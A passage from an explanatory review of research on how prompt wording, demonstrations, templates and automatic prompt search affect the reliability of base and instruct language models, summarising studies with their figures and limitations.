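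With five examples per prompt, the standard error rises to about 20 points, and by the same calculation, choosing the top-scoring prompt closes 24% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. That is within the range Perez and colleagues found. But by this calculation 40 examples should close 57% of the gap, and in their experiments going from 5 to 40 examples brought no clear improvement, so chance can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be that they chose prompts by the probability of the right answer but judged them by accuracy, and a prompt can do better than another on one measure but worse on the other.

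The gap to the best prompt is probably also somewhat overstated. The best prompt was chosen by its accuracy on the test questions, so its score is biased upward, like the winner's score in the calculation.

### Similar examples for every question

Another option is to build a new prompt for each request from similar requests, rather than look for one good prompt. Han did this with base versions of Llama 2 and a pool of 9,716 requests, each with an answer from ChatGPT. For each new request, a search program found the most similar ones in the pool and put them in the prompt with their answers, with the closest match last. About nine of these examples fit in the 3,000 tokens set aside for them.

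GPT-4 then compared the answers to 300 test requests with those of text-davinci-003, an instruct model from OpenAI.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | None | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | About 11, chosen at random | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | About 9, similar to the request | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruct | None | 84.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | About 9, similar to the request | 88.5% |

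The win rate rose from 11.4% to 78.4%, but most of the gain came from including any demonstrations at all. Choosing similar ones added about 15 points. The method needs no labelled examples for comparing prompts, and it worked on both sizes of Llama 2 without adjustment. But it needs thousands of good answers, which in this case came from another developer's instruct model, so the result mainly shows how to reuse an existing assistant's answers.

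Examples similar to a request can also conflict with each other. In one test, the user asked the model for a brutal insult with swearing. The search found two requests that ChatGPT had refused, including one for a dirty joke, and three harmless ones that it had answered. With these examples in the prompt, the base models sometimes declined politely and sometimes swore at the user. Han suspects the mixture of refusals and answers caused this.

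### Rewriting the demonstrations

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval did much worse than URIAL's three fixed examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.38 with demonstrations retrieved for similarity and 4.15 with URIAL. This doesn't contradict Han's result, because the search had only a few dozen candidates instead of thousands, and the closest match in such a small pool may not be very similar. Han also didn't compare retrieval with a carefully written fixed prompt.

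Hua, Qu and colleagues wanted to find out what makes URIAL's examples work and to produce others like them automatically. Their procedure was:

1. Have the base model answer 50 questions with no demonstrations, and again with one candidate demonstration in the prompt. A judge model rates both sets of answers.
2. Take the average improvement as the candidate's "value impact". If *v* is the rating, *o* the answer without the candidate and *o_c* the answer with it, this is the mean of *v*(*o_c*) − *v*(*o*) over the 50 questions.
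3. Keep the 20 best candidates from a collection of ordinary conversations and the 20 best from a collection of harmful requests.
4. Have GPT-4o rewrite the answers. Ordinary ones become longer and more conversational, with an introduction, a list and a summary. In some sets, answers to harmful requests become a refusal followed by a reason and some advice.
5. Search for the set of three with the highest value impact.

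They tested the resulting sets on three base models with MT-Bench (scored from 1 to 10) and a mix of ordinary and harmful requests similar to URIAL's.

| Base model | Mixed test: URIAL | Mixed test: two ordinary, one refusal | Mixed test: three ordinary | MT-Bench: URIAL | MT-Bench: two ordinary, one refusal | MT-Bench: three ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 4.16 | 3.95 | 4.70 | 4.74 | 4.93 |
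| Mistral 7B | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.55 | 6.46 | 6.52 | 6.74 |
| OLMo 7B | 3.51 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.53 | 3.61 | 3.85 |

The improvements over URIAL are small, and on the mixed test OLMo got slightly worse. OLMo's context window of 2,048 tokens was too short for the prompts, so the researchers had to cut parts of them. The example sets transferred between models about as well as URIAL did, which suggests that examples like these mostly convey something general about how to answer.

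The best set of demonstrations depended more on the test than on the model. Including a demonstration of refusing helped on the mixed test, where a fifth of the questions are harmful requests, but slightly hurt performance on MT-Bench. Choosing between these sets therefore requires some idea of what users will ask.

Rewriting seems to have mattered more than picking the right candidates. With a set of three top candidates that had not been rewritten, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.31 on the mixed test. With the same rewriting and search, ratings on the 50 questions improved by 1.43 points when starting from random candidates and 1.53 when starting from top candidates. Both gains are probably overstated, because the search had used those questions to choose the sets. Zhao and colleagues' greedy search for assistant demonstrations had the same problem.

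### Averaging over templates

Averaging predictions over several prompts may be safer than choosing one. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) ran the same question through five randomly chosen templates, averaged each label's probability, and took the label with the highest average. This needs no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations, but it takes five times as much computation as a single prompt.

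The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with two demonstrations, and its standard deviation.

| Base model | One template | Five templates averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79 ± 17 | 85 ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 ± 14 | 95 ± 1 |
| Falcon 40B | 79 ± 17 | 93 ± 1 |

Averaging made the results steadier and also better than those of a typical template, because the model is often nearly undecided with a bad template and confident with a good one. If three templates give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45 for a positive review, the average is 0.60, which gives the right answer even though two of the templates got it wrong. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, and Voronov and colleagues found that voting worked poorly on tasks with many labels.

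Averaging can't remove a bias that all the templates share, such as one caused by the demonstrations. Calibration may help with that, and combining it with five templates gave the best results for the Falcon models. Averaging also requires a fixed list of answers. It can't combine five different essays, so it offers little to someone who wants a base model to write as an assistant.

The study covered 19 base models and two instruct models. Averaging over random templates helped both kinds, and it involves no tuned prompt that could fail to transfer. Reusing one chosen template across models was much less reliable. The researchers listed each model's ten best templates out of 30, then compared the lists for each pair of models by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio would be about a fifth for two random lists, and it exceeded half for only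 a few pairs.

Perez and colleagues had more success with transfer. The prompts with the highest test accuracy for one model worked reasonably well on others of similar size. The difference may be due to the candidate prompts. Theirs included automatic paraphrases and phrases from Wikipedia, which vary in how clearly they express a fact, and a clumsy one is probably bad for every model. The templates in the later study were all sensible and differed only in details, such as "label:" or "target:" and a space or a line break. An advantage that a human reader can see in advance may be more likely to carry over than one found only by testing.

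Voronov and colleagues also tested two published methods for choosing demonstrations. Across ten random templates, the methods often did worse than picking demonstrations at random. The original templates may not have been among the ten, so the methods may still work as their developers reported. But if a method needs a particular template, users still have to choose that template, which is also difficult.

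### Letting a model write the prompt

A program can search through far more prompts than a person would. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose instructions for a task and a program keep the ones that scored best. When given to an InstructGPT model, the selected instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

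A later method, OPRO, searches in rounds. A language model receives a list of earlier instructions with their scores and proposes new ones, which the program scores and adds to the list. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports that, when the base model PaLM 2-L solved the problems, this improved on human-written zero-shot instructions by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best instruction only matched an ordinary few-shot prompt with worked demonstrations. The instructions OPRO found also helped on other maths benchmarks, which is evidence that they transfer between tasks but not evidence that they transfer between models.

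The method did badly with weaker models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried it on the same problems with Llama 2:

| Prompt | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.8% | 39.4% |
| The same phrase with two worked examples | 37.2% | 48.7% |
| The instruction that OPRO found | 31.2% | 28.0% |

For the larger model, the search selected "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to school maths. Two worked examples, which required no search, did far better.

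Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made the search more efficient by using text as well as scores. Their program runs the current prompt on a few training examples and collects the model's reasoning and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model uses this text to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, the program tests it on a validation set. For the next revision, the program often chooses a prompt that did best on particular examples over the one with the highest average score, because the chosen prompt may contain useful instructions that the highest-scoring one lacks.

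One starting prompt was a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The final version was a page of rules, including one to look for the wider region when the first document covered only a small parish. Across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs, so even GEPA's smallest search took nearly 700. GEPA chooses the winning prompt by its score on the validation set, which makes that score too high, but Agrawal and colleagues measured the final results on separate questions.

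Both models in the GEPA study, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, are instruct models. A page of rules suits a model trained to follow instructions, but a base model might continue it with more rules. GEPA's results are therefore weak evidence about base models, although the same kind of search could work on demonstrations.

Researchers are still working on automatic prompt search. *AdaGEPA* (2026) cites at least seven other papers from 2026, and several of the works it cites are about choosing which examples to test prompts on. The labelled examples that Perez and colleagues wanted researchers to count are evidently still a large part of the resources a search needs.

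### What a failed prompt proves

One prompt that works reliably is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the prompt was bad, as one of GPT-3's early users argued. The first results on two tasks understated what GPT-3 could do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance with Brown and colleagues' prompt, but users later reported scores above 70% with better prompts. In translation from French, a prompt with ten demonstrations did worse than simply labelling the lines "French:" and "English:".

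Each additional failed prompt adds only a little evidence that no prompt will work. If a tenth of the prompts that a researcher might write would work, twenty random attempts would all fail 12% of the time. Twenty failures in a row show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that no more than about 14% of such prompts work. They provide no evidence about kinds of prompt that the researcher didn't think of.

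Some failures are better evidence than others that a model can't do a task. If a base model responds to a maths problem with three more problems, it hasn't attempted the task. By contrast, one early user tested GPT-3 on parity, which is whether a string of binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The model gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A model with even a partial grasp of the task should have favoured the right answer, so this result is much better evidence that GPT-3 couldn't do the task from demonstrations.

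Successes need checking too, because a prompt can succeed by chance. If a model guesses at random under each of twenty prompts, the chance that at least one answer to a four-option question is right is over 99%. A prompt found by searching therefore has to work on new questions before it shows that the model has an ability. It also mustn't supply the ability being tested, as the summaries in Lake and colleagues' prompts partly did.

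Even when a prompt works, a user might not have been able to find it. If researchers find a prompt with a thousand labelled examples and it holds up on new questions, they have shown that the model has the ability, but someone with five examples may still pick a prompt that doesn't bring it out. For this reason, Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, how the researchers chose among them, and how many examples the choice used. The same record would make negative claims more useful. Instead of writing that a model can't do a task, researchers would write that it failed with these twenty prompts, this many demonstrations and these decoding parameters, and readers could judge how hard they had looked.

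## Have scale and instruction tuning made prompting reliable?

Most of the evidence so far on order and layout comes from base models released between 2019 and 2023. Models have since grown, and nearly everyone now uses instruct models. If size and further training make models less sensitive to these choices, the problem may be mostly limited to older models.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested this on 50 open models, both base and instruct. They mainly used multiple-choice questions, each in five layouts that differed in details such as letter case and separators. They checked whether the answer or the score changed, as other studies usually do, and also measured whether the same words in the question push the model towards the right answer in every layout.

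### Which words produce the answer

One question was which of chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles does NOT lay eggs. A model correctly chose dogs, but switched to chickens when the researchers changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS".

To find out what changed, their method hides words of the question and the options in every possible combination. Each time, it records the log-odds of the right answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability. Suppose the log-odds are −1.0 when every word is hidden. Showing only "lay" raises them by 0.1, showing only "eggs" raises them by 0.5, and showing both raises them by 1.2. The two words together add 0.6 more than they do separately, and this extra amount is their interaction. For any set of words *S*, the interaction is

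$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S'),$$

where *v*(*S′*) is the log-odds when only the words in *S′* are visible. Adding up all the interactions, plus the value with every word hidden, gives back the model's actual log-odds.

In the example, changing the heading hardly affected the interaction of "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. A person would need roughly those four words to answer the question, so the new heading seems to have disrupted something relevant to it.

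This measure is unaffected by the simplest kind of bias. If a layout raised the log-odds of the right answer by the same amount whichever words were visible, the increase would cancel out of every interaction. The measure therefore detects changes that a uniform correction for bias, such as contextual calibration, couldn't fix.

### What makes a model steadier

The sensitivity score compares each interaction's value in one layout, *a*, with its value in another, *b*:

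$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}.$$

Qin and colleagues average this over all interactions that are reasonably large in at least one of the two layouts. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. Four things went with lower scores:

- **Instruction tuning.** Almost every instruct model scored lower than its base version.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models scored lower.
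- **A dense network.** Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, scored higher than ordinary models, even with a similar number of weights in use. A new layout may send the same words through different sub-networks.
- **Demonstrations.** Few-shot prompts gave lower scores than zero-shot ones, and for most models the first demonstration made the largest difference.

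The last finding fits the format spread results, where going from one demonstration to five hardly helped LLaMA-2-70B. If most of the benefit comes from the first demonstration, that comparison would miss it because it had no condition without demonstrations.

The 50 scores ranged from 1.27 for the instruct model Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base model Mistral 7B v0.3. Even the best score is high, since a model would get it if every interaction kept its sign but became about 4.5 times larger or smaller.

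The same four patterns appeared on open-ended tasks from the Dolly-15k collection, including when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or reordered the instructions. The patterns are therefore not specific to multiple-choice questions or to changes in punctuation.

### When the answer stays the same

In the examples that Qin and colleagues show, 60 to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. An interaction was unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across the whole dataset, only 3 to 7% of interactions were stable when the answer changed.

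This could mean that a model that looks reliable is close to giving a different answer. The scores tend to be higher for models whose answers change more often between layouts, so they measure something relevant. But the interactions come from questions with words missing, which no user would send. A model could respond erratically to these and still be dependable on complete questions. The score also treats all sign changes alike. If an interaction passes the size threshold in one layout, a small shift from just above zero to just below it in the other can count as much as a complete reversal.

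The study reports that interactions among many words are the least stable, and that all four factors stabilize mainly the interactions among few words. Some of this pattern may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among *k* words combines 2*ᵏ* separate measurements. If a new layout shifted each measurement randomly and independently, the typical shift in the interaction would be 2^(*k*/2) times the shift in a single measurement, which is twice as large for two words and 16 times as large for eight. Interactions among many words would then look unstable even if the model handled complicated questions no worse than simple ones.

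### Training on a single instruction

A base model and its instruct version differ by a long series of training stages, so comparing them doesn't show which stage helped. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured instruct models before and after one additional stage, which trained them on the single task of judging whether a passage answers a search query.

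Each training run used 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction. Choi then had the model rank passages under ten other instructions with the same meaning, and scored the rankings from 0 to 1 by how well they put relevant passages near the top. The table gives the standard deviation of this score across the ten instructions. For the trained models, this is averaged over three training runs.

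| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Before any of this training, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, and its score depended less on the instruction. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, while the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Training then reduced the variation by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models, even though they were trained on only one instruction for the task.

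For the 8-billion-parameter model, the result depended on whether the training instruction was short or more explicit. Neither trained version differed from the starting model by a statistically reliable amount, but the two versions differed reliably from each other, by 0.010 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.017). A third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave nearly the same difference. Gemma 2 9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable. Mistral 7B showed no such pattern.

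The scores for individual instructions suggest how this could happen. One of the ten asks only whether the passage answers the query. With it, the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.702 before training and 0.690 after training with the detailed instruction, although its average over all ten rose from 0.710 to 0.729. Perhaps the model had come to rely on the detailed instruction's definition of relevance. Training may have accidentally put some of that instruction's wording into the weights, much as context distillation deliberately does with a prompt's effect. Choi cites earlier work in which adapting a model to one prompt made it worse with other phrasings, and a method called PAFT that varies the prompt during training to avoid this.

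The method of reading the answer also made a difference on a second task, judging whether a product matches a search. After training, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy varied more between instructions when it wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Invalid answers can't explain the difference, because over 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. But the changes were half a percentage point or less, and Choi reports no confidence intervals for this task, so they could be noise.

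### Four examples can be worse than none

Demonstrations may not help a model even if rewording the prompt affects it less. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six models on sorting 300 patient messages into four levels of urgency, from self-care to emergency. The prompts contained zero, one, or three examples per level. The table gives macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

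| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

Four of the six models, including the instruct model GPT-4o mini, did worse with four examples than with none, but all six did better with twelve than with none. Someone who tried four examples with Llama 3.1 8B and gave up would have missed an improvement of nearly 0.09.

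The drops are small, and with 300 messages their confidence intervals overlap, so no single drop is convincing. Zhou and Li also didn't vary which examples they used or their order, and they chose clear cases, which may be of little use for borderline ones. Four different examples might have helped. The table is better evidence that the best number of examples is hard to guess than that four is a bad number.

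### Base models as simulated people

Some researchers now choose base models because they want text that doesn't sound like an assistant. One use is simulating users to test chat systems. Developers usually tell an instruct model to play the user, but Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model does this better. Base models already tend to write the human's turn, which is what a simulated user has to do.

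One study compared the base and instruct versions of seven models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and travel planning. Each base model received only the conversation so far, in its natural format, and continued it. Each instruct model also received an instruction to continue the conversation as the user.

In one planning task, models simulated a user with a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. Across model families, the instruct versions mentioned three to seven times as many wishes per message as the base versions or real people did. For example, when the other person opened by asking how they were, the real human replied "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." and the base model wrote "I am doing great. Thanks." The instruct model said it was in town for the day and asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

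Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chats with AI systems, and the instruct models scored considerably lower. The base models also gave more varied replies to the same conversation, but they sometimes wandered off topic or lost track of what the person wanted. The researchers therefore had an instruct model choose among several replies written by a base model, which kept nearly all of the variety.

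The study guards against misleading results by checking for agreement across measures, models and datasets. This protects against a quirk of one dataset or measure, but less well against a quirk of the prompts. The base and instruct models received different prompts, and an instruction to give short, casual replies that don't reveal everything at once might have narrowed the gap between them. The agreement is also incomplete, because in conversations about booking hotels, trains and similar services, the instruct version of Qwen2.5 14B matched the human pattern of requests and replies about as well as the base version, or better. Some of these conversations have also been public for years, so the base models may have seen them in pretraining.

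### Drawing out a trait with a description or a story

Other researchers prompt base models to study pretraining itself. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining to find out when the model forms internal directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. Like the Assistant Axis, each direction is a difference between averages, in this case the average internal vector while the model writes text that shows the trait minus the average while it writes text that shows the opposite.

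The usual method gives an instruct model a system prompt telling it to be evil and then asks it a question. For base models, the researchers wrote a description of a character called Alex, who enjoys causing harm, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". For evil, they also tried two other forms:

| Form of the prompt | What the base model continues | Usable pairs of outputs |
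|---|---|---|
| Description | A sketch of Alex, then an unfinished situation | 72% |
| Story | Example stories, then a new scenario | 28% |
| Dialogue | Example conversations, then one that stops before Alex's turn | 14% |

A pair was usable if a judge model found that both texts were coherent and showed the intended traits. For the stories, two to five examples worked better than one, perhaps because several stories with different plots but the same kind of villain make it clearer what the next story should share with them. The table doesn't show that descriptions are better in general, since the three forms also differed in their examples and situations.

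The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the internal vectors of the finished instruct model still strengthened the traits. This fits the persona selection model.

This study took more precautions against depending on one prompt than the others did. It used five phrasings for each trait and tested the directions on situations not used to find them. It also repeated the main analysis on a second model, Apertus 8B, and the comparison of prompt forms with a second judge. The three forms gave clearly different directions for evil, with cosine similarities below 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). Even so, each direction made the model's text more evil in all three kinds of test, although one of the nine increases could be due to chance.

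The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the form of the prompt, but some details do. Different forms brought out different kinds of evil, and sadism was very rare with the direction from dialogues. The choice of judge also mattered, since directions from dialogues had the weakest average effect with the first judge and the strongest with the second. A study that used only one form and one judge could easily have presented such a detail as a fact about the model.

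### Smaller, and harder to see

The problem has become smaller for instruct models. Larger models in the Qwen3 series vary much less when the instruction changes, and instruct models are also steadier than base models when the decoding parameters change. Choi's study offers only limited evidence that the problem has moved into training, since the training instruction has a reliable effect in only one of its five models, and even there the variation is far below that of the smallest model before training.

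The evidence is more mixed for base models. Larger size and a first demonstration help them too, but they remain more sensitive to the prompt than their instruct versions. Much of this sensitivity doesn't show in the main results of current research, because researchers filter out failed outputs first. A researcher who keeps only the 14% of dialogue pairs that pass a filter can still get a reliable average by generating more pairs, but someone who wants a single reply from the same prompt would usually get a poor one.

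The newest base models in these studies date from 2025, and the ones whose pretraining is traced have only 7 or 8 billion weights. If the trend with size continues, the largest base models of 2026 should be steadier. But developers don't release most of those models, so outside researchers can't settle this by giving the base and instruct versions the same questions in many layouts.
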